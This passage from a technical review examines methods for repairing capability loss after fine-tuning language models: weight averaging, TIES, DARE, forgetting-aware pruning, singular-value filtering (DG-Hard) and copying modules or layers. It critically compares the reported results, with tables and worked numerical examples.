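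All of this work concerns small classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. Researchers soon applied averaging to models that generate text, while studying the "alignment tax", the loss of earlier skills when developers train a model on human preferences. In 2024, Yong Lin and colleagues averaged models from before and after such training. Harmon and colleagues report that, of all the methods Lin's team tested, averaging gave the best trade-off between the new behaviour and the old skills.

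### Language reasoning and instruction following

Developers often build a model that can process images by attaching an image encoder to a language model and training the combination on questions about pictures. Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues, in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, measured how this affects text-only ability. One such model, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, scored below the Mistral model it was built on in seven of eight language tests, all except CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations. LLaVA models built on Vicuna, another language model, mostly kept their language scores but also got worse at grade-school mathematics.

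The repair averaged the weights of LLaVA's language model with those of the original Mistral and left the image encoder unchanged. Giving Mistral a share of about 0.1 (roughly α = 0.9) recovered most of the lost language performance. It also raised scores on three of the five vision tests, possibly because questions about pictures require language reasoning too. Larger shares brought the language scores closer to Mistral's but lowered the vision scores.

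Ratzlaff and colleagues used a variation on plain averaging called TIES, which first discards the smallest entries of Δ. They report the results of merging only as averages in a chart, so the recovery on each test is unclear. Anyone reproducing the method should also check the sign, because the printed formula adds Δ to LLaVA, which would move it further from Mistral, while their text and results describe a move towards it.

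Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 282 billion tokens of medical literature, guidelines and hospital notes. The resulting model, GatorTronLlama, scored 22.4% on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer. Meta's instruction-tuned version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 52.5%. They merged the two models in eleven proportions, including the two endpoints, where all the weight goes to one model.

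A merge of 30% clinical model and 70% Instruct scored 51.7% on IFEval. Lyu and colleagues call this 98.3% recovery because they divide the score by Instruct's. The merge closed 97.1% of the gap between the two models. It averaged 69.7% on medical tests, above both the clinical model (69.0%) and Instruct (68.5%). A merge with 60% of the clinical model did best on those tests, at 70.4%, and also scored higher than both original models on five clinical writing tasks before any further training.

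This case is limited evidence about repairing updates, for two reasons. First, GatorTronLlama was trained from the base version of Llama, not from Instruct, so neither of the merged models is an update of the other. The clinical model never had Instruct's training in following instructions, and the merge added that ability instead of restoring it. Second, the medical tests are a weak check on whether the merge preserved the clinical training, because the clinical model led Instruct by only half a percentage point on them. The merge could have discarded most of that training without visibly lowering the scores. The writing tasks are better evidence that this didn't happen.

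Lyu and colleagues also chose their settings using the same tests they report, which could explain the lead of about a point on the medical tests. The jump from 22.4% to 51.7% is far too large to come from that choice.

Their best merges used spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc instead of a straight line so that the weights keep their overall size. Plain averaging shrinks the weights when the two models' weight vectors point in different directions. If the vectors are equally long, their midpoint is 0.4% shorter than either when they are 10 degrees apart, and 13% shorter at 60 degrees. For most updates the angle is small, so the two methods give nearly the same model. In the clinical study, SLERP did better than plain averaging on all five writing tasks, but the two merges used slightly different proportions, so the improvement may not be due to SLERP.

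### When averaging fails

Harmon and colleagues averaged each of three published 7-billion-weight models with the version it came from. Two of the models, OpenThinker and OpenThinker3, were reasoning models made from Qwen2.5 Instruct, and the third was Qwen2.5-Coder. The researchers concluded that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting.

Their explanation is drift. They measure it as the size of Δ divided by the size of the old weights, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. The table shows drift for the two reasoning models, along with chance-corrected accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The old and updated scores for OpenThinker3 are ranges because they differ slightly between comparisons.

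| Updated version | Drift | Old version | Updated version alone | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 1.8% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | just over 20% | 64–68% | 64–67% | 31.7% | 24.9% |

The averaged OpenThinker3 models were far worse than either the old or the updated model. They often repeated words, phrases or numbers without reaching an answer, which is what a high loss barrier would produce.

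Qwen2.5-Coder had drifted by 87% from the base model, and Harmon and colleagues report that mixing in even a small share of the earlier checkpoint lowered its performance. The exact figures are doubtful because the reference scores in the tables for this merge match Qwen2.5-Coder and its instruction-tuned version, while the captions name the base model and Qwen2.5-Coder. If they actually merged Qwen2.5-Coder with its instruction-tuned version, the 87% figure doesn't apply to this merge.

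Averaging looks more successful for OpenThinker-7B than the paper's conclusion suggests. At α = 0.2, the averaged model recovered all of the lost overall accuracy and slightly more. On the liberal-arts subjects, OpenThinker had forgotten 15.8% of items compared with Qwen2.5 Instruct, while the averaged model had forgotten 3.7%. The averaged model also kept 71% of the update's gain on multiple-choice mathematics, where Instruct scored 65.3%, OpenThinker 72.1% and the averaged model 70.1%.

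But a model weighted 80% toward the old one will naturally forget little, and the tables for these merges leave out the competition problems that OpenThinker's training improved most. Oddly, the α = 0.8 average, which contains more of the reasoning model, scored only 63.1% on the same mathematics questions, below both of the models being averaged. With only two settings tested, it's hard to tell whether this is a real dip or a fault in the procedure.

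#### Does drift explain the failures?

The drift explanation fits several results. Schumann and colleagues' retrained classifiers were three times as far from the old version as those they had continued training, and only the latter could be averaged with it. Verma and colleagues found that a model's scores on general language tests fell as training moved it away from its starting weights.

Their product-recommendation model is a second case in which averaging clearly failed. Training lowered Gemma 3 1B's average score on eight language tests from 35.7% to 15.5%, about the level of guessing. Nearly all of this loss occurred in the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps. They tried averaging the finished model with the original in different proportions, but no average was good at both language and recommendations.

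Verma and colleagues then averaged the weights during training instead of afterwards. Whenever the share of weights whose sign differs from the original passes a limit, such as 0.75%, their method moves the model halfway back to its starting point and continues training. On sports products, this recovered 66% of the lost language score and kept 69% of the standard model's success at predicting the next product. The comparison is not entirely even, because the standard model's peak learning rate was 20 times higher, and a lower rate might have produced a model that could be averaged after training. The method requires repeating the update, so it can't repair a model that somebody else has already released.

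Drift alone still doesn't fully explain the results. At α = 0.2, the average is only a fifth of the way from Qwen2.5 Instruct to OpenThinker3, a distance of about 4% of the size of the weights. OpenThinker is 1.8% away and works normally. For accuracy to halve within 4%, the barrier would have to begin very close to the old version. That is possible, since the direction of a change matters as well as its size, but it is surprising enough that a technical fault in the merge would be worth ruling out. Drift also doesn't easily account for the clinical model, whose 282 billion tokens of extra training must have moved its weights far, yet it merged well with a sibling. Lyu and colleagues don't report how far, so the two merges can't be compared directly.

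Harmon and colleagues also suggest that they merged too few models, since earlier studies often combined eight or more. This explanation is less convincing, because all of the bird, voice-assistant and clinical results above came from merging two models. Adding more updated versions helped Schumann and colleagues, but on MASSIVE with more data the first average had already halved the negative flips. Extra models can improve an average that already works, but there is little reason to think they would fix one that produces repeated phrases.

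No study has established a safe limit for drift. The evidence from language models is limited to a handful of cases, including one success at 1.8% and one failure at just over 20%. Drift takes little compute to calculate and is worth checking first, but a more direct test is to build the α = 0.5 average and read some of its answers. If they are incoherent, the two versions are probably not linearly connected, and a finer search over α is unlikely to find a coherent model except very close to one endpoint.

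Even when averaging works, a single α shrinks useful and harmful changes by the same factor. LiNeS, a 2025 method that Verma and colleagues describe but did not test on their own models, uses a different coefficient for each layer to rescale Δ before adding it back to the old weights. Singular-value filtering goes further by separating the changes within each matrix, so it can remove some completely and keep others at full strength.

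## Removing part of the update: pruning and singular-value filtering

Pruning and filtering keep part of the weight difference Δ, set the rest to zero and add the result to the old weights. Researchers hope that the kept part carries the new skill and that the discarded part caused the losses.

Most of these methods come from research on combining several fine-tuned models or storing them compactly. The goal of that research was to discard most of Δ without changing what the fine-tuned model could do. A repair has to change the updated model's behaviour on the tests where it got worse, so a method can meet the original goal without repairing anything.

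### Task arithmetic and TIES

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic in 2022. It adds up the weight differences of several models fine-tuned from the same ancestor, multiplies the sum by a coefficient λ and adds the result to the ancestor's weights. With one update, this gives W(old) + λΔ, which is weight averaging with α = λ.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, tried to stop the updates from interfering with one another. Their method has three steps:

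1. Trim: in each update, keep the largest changes (by default the top 20%) and set the others to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge: average only the changes that have this sign, multiply by λ and add the result to the old weight.

If two updates change a weight by 0.03 and −0.01, plain averaging changes it by 0.01 and TIES changes it by 0.03. With only one update, there are no conflicting signs and nothing to average, so TIES only trims and scales the update. Ratzlaff and colleagues used this reduced form of TIES to restore LLaVA's language skills.

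Yadav and colleagues found that eleven fine-tuned models did about as well on their own tasks with only the largest 20% of their weight changes as with all of them. The small changes therefore contribute little to the new skills, but this result does not show whether they cause the losses.

### DARE

DARE ("drop and rescale"), introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023), sets a random share p of the entries of Δ to zero and divides the others by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, one change in ten is kept and becomes ten times as large. Each output of a module is a sum over many weights, so on average the remaining changes add up to the same total as before. Yu and colleagues removed 90% of Δ, and 99% in models with 70 billion weights, with little effect on the trained skills.

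The total is right on average, but it becomes more random as p rises. Suppose 100 changed weights each add 0.01 to an output, for a total of 1. At p = 0.9, about ten survive and each adds 0.1, so the total usually falls between 0.7 and 1.3. At p = 0.99, each survivor adds 1. There is a 37% chance that no change survives and the total is 0, a 37% chance that exactly one survives, and a 26% chance that the total is 2 or more. In general, if the changes contribute c₁ to cₙ, the standard deviation of the error is:

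√(p / (1 − p)) × √(c₁² + … + cₙ²)

The factor that depends on p is 1 when DARE drops half the changes, 3 at 90% and about 10 at 99%.

In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved an error bound that grows in the same way. They also tested BERT, a small language model, on judging whether film reviews are positive. With 99% of Δ removed, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 51.0%, about the level of guessing. Multiplying the remaining values by about 30 instead of 100 makes the average change too small but less random. A factor tuned on validation data brought accuracy back up to 85.6%.

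DARE also works only when the weight changes are small. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually moved weights by less than 0.002, but continued pretraining moved them by up to about 0.03, and DARE failed on those models.

At best, DARE reproduces the updated model, including its lost capabilities. Without the rescaling, it moves the model back towards the old version, but a module's average output is then the same as with weight averaging at α = 1 − p, and DARE adds random errors to it.

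### Forgetting-aware pruning

Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, designed a pruning rule for repair. Their method, FAPM, assumes that a change does more damage when it is large relative to the weight it alters. It gives each change a score, keeps the 10% with the highest scores and reverts the rest:

score = |Δ| − mean|W(old)| × |Δ| / |W(old)|

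The mean covers all the old weights in the matrix. The formula rearranges to |Δ| × (1 − mean|W(old)| / |W(old)|), which is negative for every weight smaller than average. If the average size is 0.02, a change of 0.001 to a weight of 0.04 scores 0.0005 and a change of 0.003 to a weight of 0.01 scores −0.003, so FAPM ranks the smaller change higher. Huang and colleagues' claim that FAPM keeps most of the largest changes seems unlikely, because if the weights follow a bell curve, more than half of them are smaller than average and score below zero.

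They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on eight tasks. The table shows three of the Llama results. Each cell gives the average score on four general tests (Chinese exams, MMLU, GSM8K and programming), then the score on the trained task, both in percent.

| Trained on | Old version | Updated version | Largest 10% of changes | FAPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiQA | 62.0 / 91.3 | 12.4 / 96.6 | 12.9 / 96.4 | 62.9 / 96.4 |
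| Winogrande | 62.0 / 51.9 | 17.1 / 82.0 | 57.7 / 82.8 | 61.8 / 82.4 |
| SQuAD | 62.0 / 37.1 | 15.6 / 64.6 | 33.2 / 64.1 | 60.6 / 63.7 |

On WikiQA, keeping only the largest changes preserved both the new skill and nearly all the damage, while FAPM appears to keep the skill with almost none of the damage. However, the paper's figures for this comparison conflict. In another of its tables, keeping the largest 10% of the changes gave 62.1% on the general tests after WikiQA training and 61.8% after Winogrande, about the same as FAPM. One set of figures must be wrong or mislabeled, and the advantage of FAPM's scoring rule depends on which set it is.

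The right amount to prune also depends on how the developer trained the model. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, freezes the old weights and trains a small addition to each matrix. When Huang and colleagues removed 90% of a LoRA update trained on SQuAD, Llama's score on that task fell from 64.8% to 45.6%. Removing 3% left the score at 64.4% and still restored performance on the general tests.

### Splitting an update into directions

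All these methods decide about one weight at a time, but a skill may depend on a pattern of small changes across a whole matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such patterns by writing a matrix as a sum of pieces:

Δ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength s, its singular value. The piece takes the component of the module's input along v, multiplies it by s and adds that much of u to the output. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

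For example, a Δ with rows (0.03, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.03) is the sum of two pieces. One has 0.02 in all four positions and a singular value of 0.04. The other has rows (0.01, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.01) and a singular value of 0.02. Removing the weaker piece leaves 0.02 everywhere, so no entry becomes zero and two grow. Pruning the smaller half of the entries would instead keep both values of 0.03 and set the other two to zero, which returns those two weights to their values before the update.

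### DG-Hard

Abro and Tahir use this decomposition in a repair method called DG-Hard. They assume that Δ is the sum of a signal, made up of a few strong pieces that carry the new skill, and noise, which is random and independent from one entry to the next. In their account, the noise builds up because each small random batch of training examples also moves the weights in ways unrelated to the task, and nothing in training removes these changes.

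DG-Hard processes each matrix separately:

1. Subtract the old matrix from the updated one to get Δ.
2. Calculate the SVD of Δ.
3. Estimate the noise level from the median singular value.
4. Calculate a threshold from the noise level and the shape of the matrix.
5. Discard every piece whose singular value is not above the threshold, and add the others to the old matrix at full strength.

The threshold comes from statistics. If an n × n matrix contains only noise with standard deviation σ, and n is large, practically all its singular values lie below 2σ√n. Matan Gavish and David Donoho showed in 2014 that the cut that minimizes the expected squared difference between the kept pieces and the true signal is slightly higher, at (4/√3)σ√n, or about 2.309σ√n. Pieces with singular values just above 2σ√n contain so much noise that keeping them adds more error than it removes.

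Nobody knows σ in advance. But if only a few pieces carry signal, the median singular value belongs to the noise, and theory puts it at about 0.808σ√n. Dividing 2.309 by 0.808 gives the rule for a square matrix:

threshold ≈ 2.858 × median singular value

Suppose a 7 × 7 matrix has singular values of 9.0, 4.0, 2.6, 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. (Real matrices have thousands, and the theory requires large matrices.) The median is 1.0, so the threshold is 2.858. DG-Hard keeps the pieces with singular values of 9.0 and 4.0 and discards the other five. It discards the 2.6 piece because 2.6 is below the threshold, even though it is above the noise limit of about 2.48.

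The multiplier is smaller for other shapes, about 2.0 for an 8,192 × 3,072 matrix. Abro and Tahir show that only 30 of the 3,072 singular values passed the threshold in one such matrix from a fine-tuned Llama model. Repairing a whole model took at most three minutes on one GPU.

### Results on 14 fine-tuned models

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on seven tasks each, including medical exams, logic questions and yes/no questions. They tested every model on its own task and on nine others, then compared DG-Hard with averaging at α = 0.5 and with FAPM at 90% pruning. The table gives their percentage scores for recovering losses, leaving unchanged tests undamaged, keeping incidental gains and performing the trained task.

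| Method | Healed | Non-damage | Preserved | On-task retention | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9 | 85.4 | 73.1 | 97.3 | 83.3 |
| Averaging, α = 0.5 | 76.3 | 90.2 | 55.8 | 97.5 | 76.4 |
| FAPM | 86.9 | 97.6 | −6.2 | 77.8 | 0.0 |

DG-Hard and averaging restored lost capabilities about equally well; their 4.6-point difference is within the margin of error. DG-Hard's lead comes from preserving more of the gains on tests outside the training task. Where the update had raised such a score by 20 to 40 points, DG-Hard kept 80% of the gain and averaging kept 55%. This fits the theory, because averaging halves every piece of Δ, while DG-Hard leaves the strongest pieces intact. Averaging did better on the four losses of more than 20 points, but four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

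The advantage also depends on the model. To compare the methods on each fine-tuned model, Abro and Tahir combined its average score on the nine outside tests with its score on the trained task. By this measure, DG-Hard won six of the seven Qwen cases and tied the other. Among the seven Llama cases, averaging won four, DG-Hard won one and two were ties. In all four cases that averaging won, it also kept more of the trained skill:

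| Llama trained on | Old version | Updated version | Averaging | DG-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 59.6 | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.9 |
| StrategyQA | 65.2 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 69.1 |
| ReClor | 48.6 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| BoolQ | 78.6 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 86.3 |

On StrategyQA, averaging kept 79% of the gain from training and DG-Hard only 56%. On-task retention hides this difference, at 98% and 96%.

### The medical model

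The most damaged of the 14 models was the Qwen model whose arithmetic collapsed after training on medical exams. These are its scores before and after each repair:

| Test | Old version | Updated version | Averaging | DG-Hard | FAPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (trained) | 63.1 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 60.9 |
| GSM8K | 93.0 | 1.1 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 92.8 |
| MATH-500 | 53.2 | 26.4 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 49.8 |
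| TriviaQA | 47.7 | 36.7 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 46.7 |
| HellaSwag | 50.6 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 88.2 | 50.1 |
| MMLU | 60.4 | 75.5 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 60.5 |

Averaging and DG-Hard both restored most of the arithmetic and kept the entire medical gain. Averaging recovered slightly more on GSM8K, but the two tied overall. FAPM had the best GSM8K score, but it returned the model almost exactly to the old version and lost the medical training.

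The damaged model could probably still do arithmetic despite its collapse on GSM8K. It solved 26.4% of MATH-500, whose competition problems are much harder than GSM8K's grade-school word problems. The GSM8K prompt included eight worked examples and the MATH-500 prompt had none, so the medical training may have changed how the model responded to the longer prompt. If so, the large recovery on GSM8K is evidence that these repairs can bring back a hidden ability, but not that they can restore an erased one.

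### Repairs that cause new losses

When Abro and Tahir applied DG-Hard to the Qwen model fine-tuned on ReClor, a test of logical reading, its TriviaQA score fell from 47.1% to 28.9%. The model had scored 47.7% before fine-tuning, so the repair caused almost all of the loss. Its GSM8K score also fell, from 85.3% to 82.5%, instead of recovering towards its original 93.0%.

The Qwen model trained on WikiQA had a similar problem with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The old version scored 86.4% and the updated one 89.9%. DG-Hard lowered the score to 78.7% and averaging lowered it to 80.7%, so both repaired models scored below even the old version.

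The summary scores partly hide these cases because the loss of 18 points on TriviaQA counts the same as a loss of three points. DG-Hard harmed six of the 41 unchanged tests, and averaging harmed four. Anyone applying either repair should therefore also test abilities that the update did not change.

### Comparing repairs of equal size

Abro and Tahir tried averaging only at α = 0.5, so another value might have done better. They partly address this in an appendix by comparing the methods on two fine-tuned models, first at their default settings and then with settings meant to keep half of Δ's size. The table shows the results for the Qwen model trained on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. The combined score in the table covers five outside tests.

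| Repair | Share of Δ's size | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Winogrande (trained) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (updated version) | 1.00 | 57.1 | 87.3 | 89.7 | |
| Averaging, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 91.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| TIES, default | 1.00 | 57.3 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 0.0 |
| DARE, default | 1.16 | 56.3 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 7.9 |
| DG-Hard, default | 0.31 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 89.4 | 72.6 |
| TIES, stronger trimming | 0.50 | 92.7 | 47.3 | 68.0 | 21.3 |
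| DARE, no rescaling | 0.35 | 92.4 | 47.3 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| DG-Hard, lower threshold | 0.50 | 90.3 | 87.1 | 89.3 | 81.5 |

At their default settings, TIES and DARE did not repair the damage, as expected from their design. With stronger settings, they recovered GSM8K but lost the update's gains. Only DG-Hard kept HellaSwag and Winogrande high while restoring most of GSM8K. At the same share of Δ's size, it scored 14 points higher than averaging on this model and 18 points higher on the Llama model trained on medical exams. This is the best evidence that choosing parts of the update by direction works better than choosing them by individual weight.

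It also shows that the theoretical threshold was too strict. Lowering it raised the combined score from 72.6 to 81.5 on the Qwen model and from 79.5 to 90.4 on the Llama model. Abro and Tahir present the lack of settings as an advantage, but here tuning would have raised DG-Hard's score by more than its default lead over averaging. Tuning α might also improve averaging, so a fair test would tune both methods.

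The DARE results are doubtful. Dropping half the entries and doubling the rest should multiply the size of Δ by 1.41, but the reported factor is 1.155, which is what dropping a quarter and rescaling to match would give. Abro and Tahir attribute the difference to chance, which is implausible with billions of entries. Their version without rescaling also kept only 0.35 of Δ's size instead of the intended half.

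The TIES result may help explain why FAPM did so much worse here than in Huang and colleagues' experiments, even though both teams used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. TIES reverted 80% of the entries without measurably reducing the size of Δ, so those entries must already have been close to zero. Rounding could have caused this. Abro and Tahir trained in bfloat16, which stores only two or three significant digits, so a change of 0.0001 registers on a weight of 0.005 but disappears on a weight of 0.05. Most of the surviving changes would then be on small weights, which are the ones FAPM reverts. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two teams also used different models.

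### Is the discarded part really noise?

Some theory supports the idea that a new skill occupies few directions. Crisostomi shows that, under standard assumptions, Δ approximates a gradient, the direction that reduces error fastest. Gradients tend to concentrate in a few directions, so Δ does too.

The direct evidence that the rest is noise is weaker. Abro and Tahir measured how closely the singular values of the Llama matrix with 30 strong pieces followed the distribution expected of pure noise. The match was 93.1% for the whole of Δ and 94.0% for the discarded part. But removing 30 values out of 3,072 can hardly change the distribution, so the second figure adds little to the first. Pieces whose singular values look random could also still have a function.

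*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) shows that directions with small singular values can be important. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT's weight matrices before fine-tuning had little effect on the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced accuracy sharply, so fine-tuning had made those directions important. The experiment does not test DG-Hard directly, because it decomposed whole weight matrices and not the difference between two versions.

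One reason is that a piece's effect depends on the inputs as well as on its singular value. A weak piece matters if real inputs point strongly along its direction. Two training methods take this into account:

- *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) estimates how much changing each direction would help the new task and how much it would alter a module's outputs on inputs from old tasks.
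- *Efficient Rehearsal for Continual Learning in ASR via Singular Value Tuning* (2026), on speech recognition, splits Δ into pieces as DG-Hard does, but learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each piece from data.

Both need examples and further training, which DG-Hard avoids.

Abro and Tahir acknowledge that DG-Hard would delete a skill that is spread over many weak directions. Such a skill would also distort the noise estimate by raising the median singular value, which would raise the threshold. They did not test continued pretraining on a large body of varied text, which seems more likely to produce this kind of update than fine-tuning on a single task.

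With LoRA, DG-Hard has the opposite problem and removes almost nothing, even if the update caused damage. A LoRA update might have 16 non-zero singular values in a matrix with thousands, so the median, and therefore the threshold, is zero apart from rounding error.

The experiments used only two models, with three and four billion weights, and one training run per task. No independent group appears to have repeated them. For now, DG-Hard is worth trying alongside averaging after ordinary fine-tuning, especially if the update brought large gains outside its own task. It also restored some refusals of harmful requests that fine-tuning had weakened.

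### Filtering only some modules

Abro and Tahir also applied DG-Hard to parts of the network. On the Qwen model trained on Winogrande, filtering only the feed-forward modules raised GSM8K from 57.1% to 89.2%, slightly more than the 87.7% from filtering every matrix. Filtering only the attention modules raised it to just 58.5%. The damage to arithmetic in this model was therefore mostly in the feed-forward changes, and a repair could leave the updated attention modules unchanged. On the Llama model trained on medical exams, where fine-tuning had done little harm, the choice of modules made much less difference.

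## Copying whole modules or layers from one version to the other

Weight copying completely undoes the update in a few chosen parts of the model. Researchers have copied parts as small as one attention head, but the simplest methods copy whole linear modules or layers. In one damaged model, filtering only the feed-forward modules restored most of its arithmetic ability, which suggests that copying only some modules might be enough.

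### Choosing modules by activation

Yoon and colleagues look for the right modules by running both versions on the task in question. Whichever version scores higher is the donor, and the other is the recipient. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the linear modules of both models. This leaves out the embedding table, the normalization layers (which rescale the numbers passing between modules) and the output head, which turns the last layer's output into token probabilities.
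2. Pair the modules that have the same name and shape.
3. Run both models on the same problems and record the average size of each module's output at every generated token.
4. Rank the pairs by how much these sizes differ.
5. Copy the donor's weights for the top K modules into the recipient, and train nothing.

If a module outputs the numbers h₁ to h_d for the latest token at step t, its activation is their mean absolute value:

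a(t) = (|h₁| + … + |h_d|) / d

The module's score is the average difference between the two models over all steps and problems:

s = mean of |a(donor, t) − a(recipient, t)|

Here is an invented ranking of three modules over two steps:

| Module | Donor's activations | Recipient's activations | Differences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, feed-forward | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.40 |
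| Layer 12, attention | 1.10, 1.40 | 1.30, 1.20 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Layer 9, attention | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.05, 0.15 | 0.10 |

With K = 2, the recipient gets the donor's modules from layers 5 and 12.

The score is easy to compute but crude. It compares the size of outputs and ignores their direction. Outputs of (0.6, −1.0) and (−0.6, 1.0) both have an activation of 0.8, so a module whose output reversed would score zero. A module can also score high because earlier modules now give it different inputs, even if the update never changed its weights, in which case copying it would do nothing. And a high score shows only that the module behaves differently on this task, which could be the reason for one of the update's gains.

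### The Phi and Gemma experiments

Yoon and colleagues tested the method on 50 problems from MATH-500. They paired Phi-3-mini with its successor, Phi-3.5-mini, and Google's Gemma-2-2B with its instruction-tuned form. For each pair they tried five limits on answer length and five values of K (8, 16, 32, 64 and 128). The table shows how many of the 50 problems each model solved, using the best K at each limit.

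| Pair | Token limit | Old version | Updated version | Recipient | After copying | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 32 | 3 | 4 | Old | 6 | 16 |
| Phi | 64 | 10 | 8 | Updated | 10 | 16 |
| Phi | 128 | 15 | 8 | Updated | 13 | 64 |
| Phi | 256 | 17 | 17 | Updated | 18 | 8 |
| Phi | 512 | 18 | 20 | Old | 20 | 8 |
| Gemma | 32 | 5 | 3 | Updated | 5 | 128 |
| Gemma | 64 | 4 | 4 | Old | 4 | 32 |
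| Gemma | 128 | 3 | 11 | Old | 5 | 64 |
| Gemma | 256 | 3 | 18 | Old | 6 | 64 |
| Gemma | 512 | 3 | 15 | Old | 7 | 64 |

The headline figures make the gains look larger than these counts do. The highest reported recovery, 300%, comes from the first row, where the recipient went from 3 correct answers to 6 and the donor had 4. The largest relative improvement, 2.33 times the recipient's original score, is Gemma's rise from 3 correct answers to 7 at 512 tokens, where the donor solved 15.

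Most of the rows also don't involve repairing an update. In the Phi tests at 32 and 512 tokens, the newer model was the donor. It was also the donor in the Gemma tests at 128 tokens and above, where copying gave the old version some of what instruction tuning had added. Two other rows are ties. Copying restored something the updated version did worse in only three rows, and in two of those the gap was two problems. The clearest case is Phi at 128 tokens, where copying closed 71% of the gap.

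### Problems with the clearest result

A rise from 8 to 13 correct answers out of 50 could be luck. If the repaired model solved five new problems and still solved the original eight, chance would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker if it failed any problems it had solved before. Yoon and colleagues chose the best of five values of K using the same problems on which they report results, which makes a lucky result more likely.

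The short length limit may have caused the loss. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores on the full MATH test of 41.3% for Phi-3-mini and 48.5% for Phi-3.5-mini, so the newer model was better at mathematics when it could write longer answers. The copied modules may only have made its answers short enough to finish within the limit.

HellaSwag performance may be a better target for a repair. Microsoft reported that Phi-3-mini scored 76.7% on this benchmark, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and that Phi-3.5-mini scored 69.4%.

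The repair at 128 tokens also replaced a large part of the network. According to Hugging Face's *Phi-3* documentation, these models combine the query, key and value projections into one module and two of the feed-forward projections into another. Each of the 32 layers therefore has four linear modules, for a total of 128. K = 64 is half of them and K = 128 is all of them, which matches the 64 attention and 64 feed-forward modules that Yoon and colleagues count at K = 128. A repair that replaces half of the modules is weak support for their interpretation that abilities are concentrated in a small set of modules.

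Copying all 128 modules replaces about 95% of Phi's weights, leaving only the recipient's embeddings, normalization and output head. At the 128-token limit, the best setting, K = 64, solved 13 problems, so copying all 128 modules solved no more than that, while the complete old version solved 15. The difference is small, but it suggests that the parts the method never copies may also matter.

Yoon and colleagues state that the repaired model keeps most of its other functions, but they tested only mathematics. The update to Phi-3.5 had raised the average score on a multilingual version of MMLU from 47.3% to 55.4% and extended the maximum text length from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. Nobody knows how much of either improvement survived the repair. The experiments also lack basic comparisons with copying the same number of randomly chosen modules and with averaging the two versions.

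### Copying layers compared with merging

Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) compared copying whole layers with merging in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, although their purpose was to combine two new skills. To build a model that could solve mathematics problems in a language other than English, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics problems and another on general instructions in the other language. They then copied the first few layers, and usually one or two of the last, from the second model into the first.

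They got the idea from an experiment much closer to a repair, in which they returned the first five and last two of the mathematics model's 32 layers to their original values. The model kept its improved mathematical ability. Fine-tuning had barely changed the first half of the network, which makes this result less surprising.

The table shows their results for Swahili on MGSM, a set of translated grade-school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned and combined models' scores are averages over several training runs.

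| Model | Swahili | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning | 24.8% | 56.0% |
| Mathematics model | 29.5% | 66.2% |
| Averaging, best setting | 29.3% | 62.0% |
| TIES, best setting | 29.5% | 60.1% |
| Layer copying, default setting | 32.4% | 64.7% |

Copying layers gave the best Swahili score and preserved 85% of the gain in English mathematics, compared with 59% for averaging and 40% for TIES. In Bengali, however, the default version of layer copying beat averaging by only 0.3 points, and in Japanese it scored 0.2 points lower. In both languages, it also scored below the mathematics model alone.

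### Why copying more modules does not steadily help

In the Phi tests, the best K ranged from 8 to 64, and Yoon and colleagues found that copying more modules often reduced the gain, probably because training adapts neighbouring modules to one another and copying separates them.

Suppose two consecutive modules multiply a number by 2 and then by 3 in the old version, and by 4 and then by 1.5 in the updated one. Both versions multiply their input by 6. Copying only the old second module into the updated version makes it multiply by 12, copying only the old first module makes it multiply by 3, and copying both makes it multiply by 6 again. A partial copy can therefore be worse than either original, and the effect of copying one module depends on which others are copied with it.

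*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) describes experiments on image models that kept some trained lower layers and retrained the layers above them from random weights. Performance could fall even when the task stayed the same. The paper attributes this to "fragile co-adapted features" in successive layers, which the upper layers could not relearn alone.

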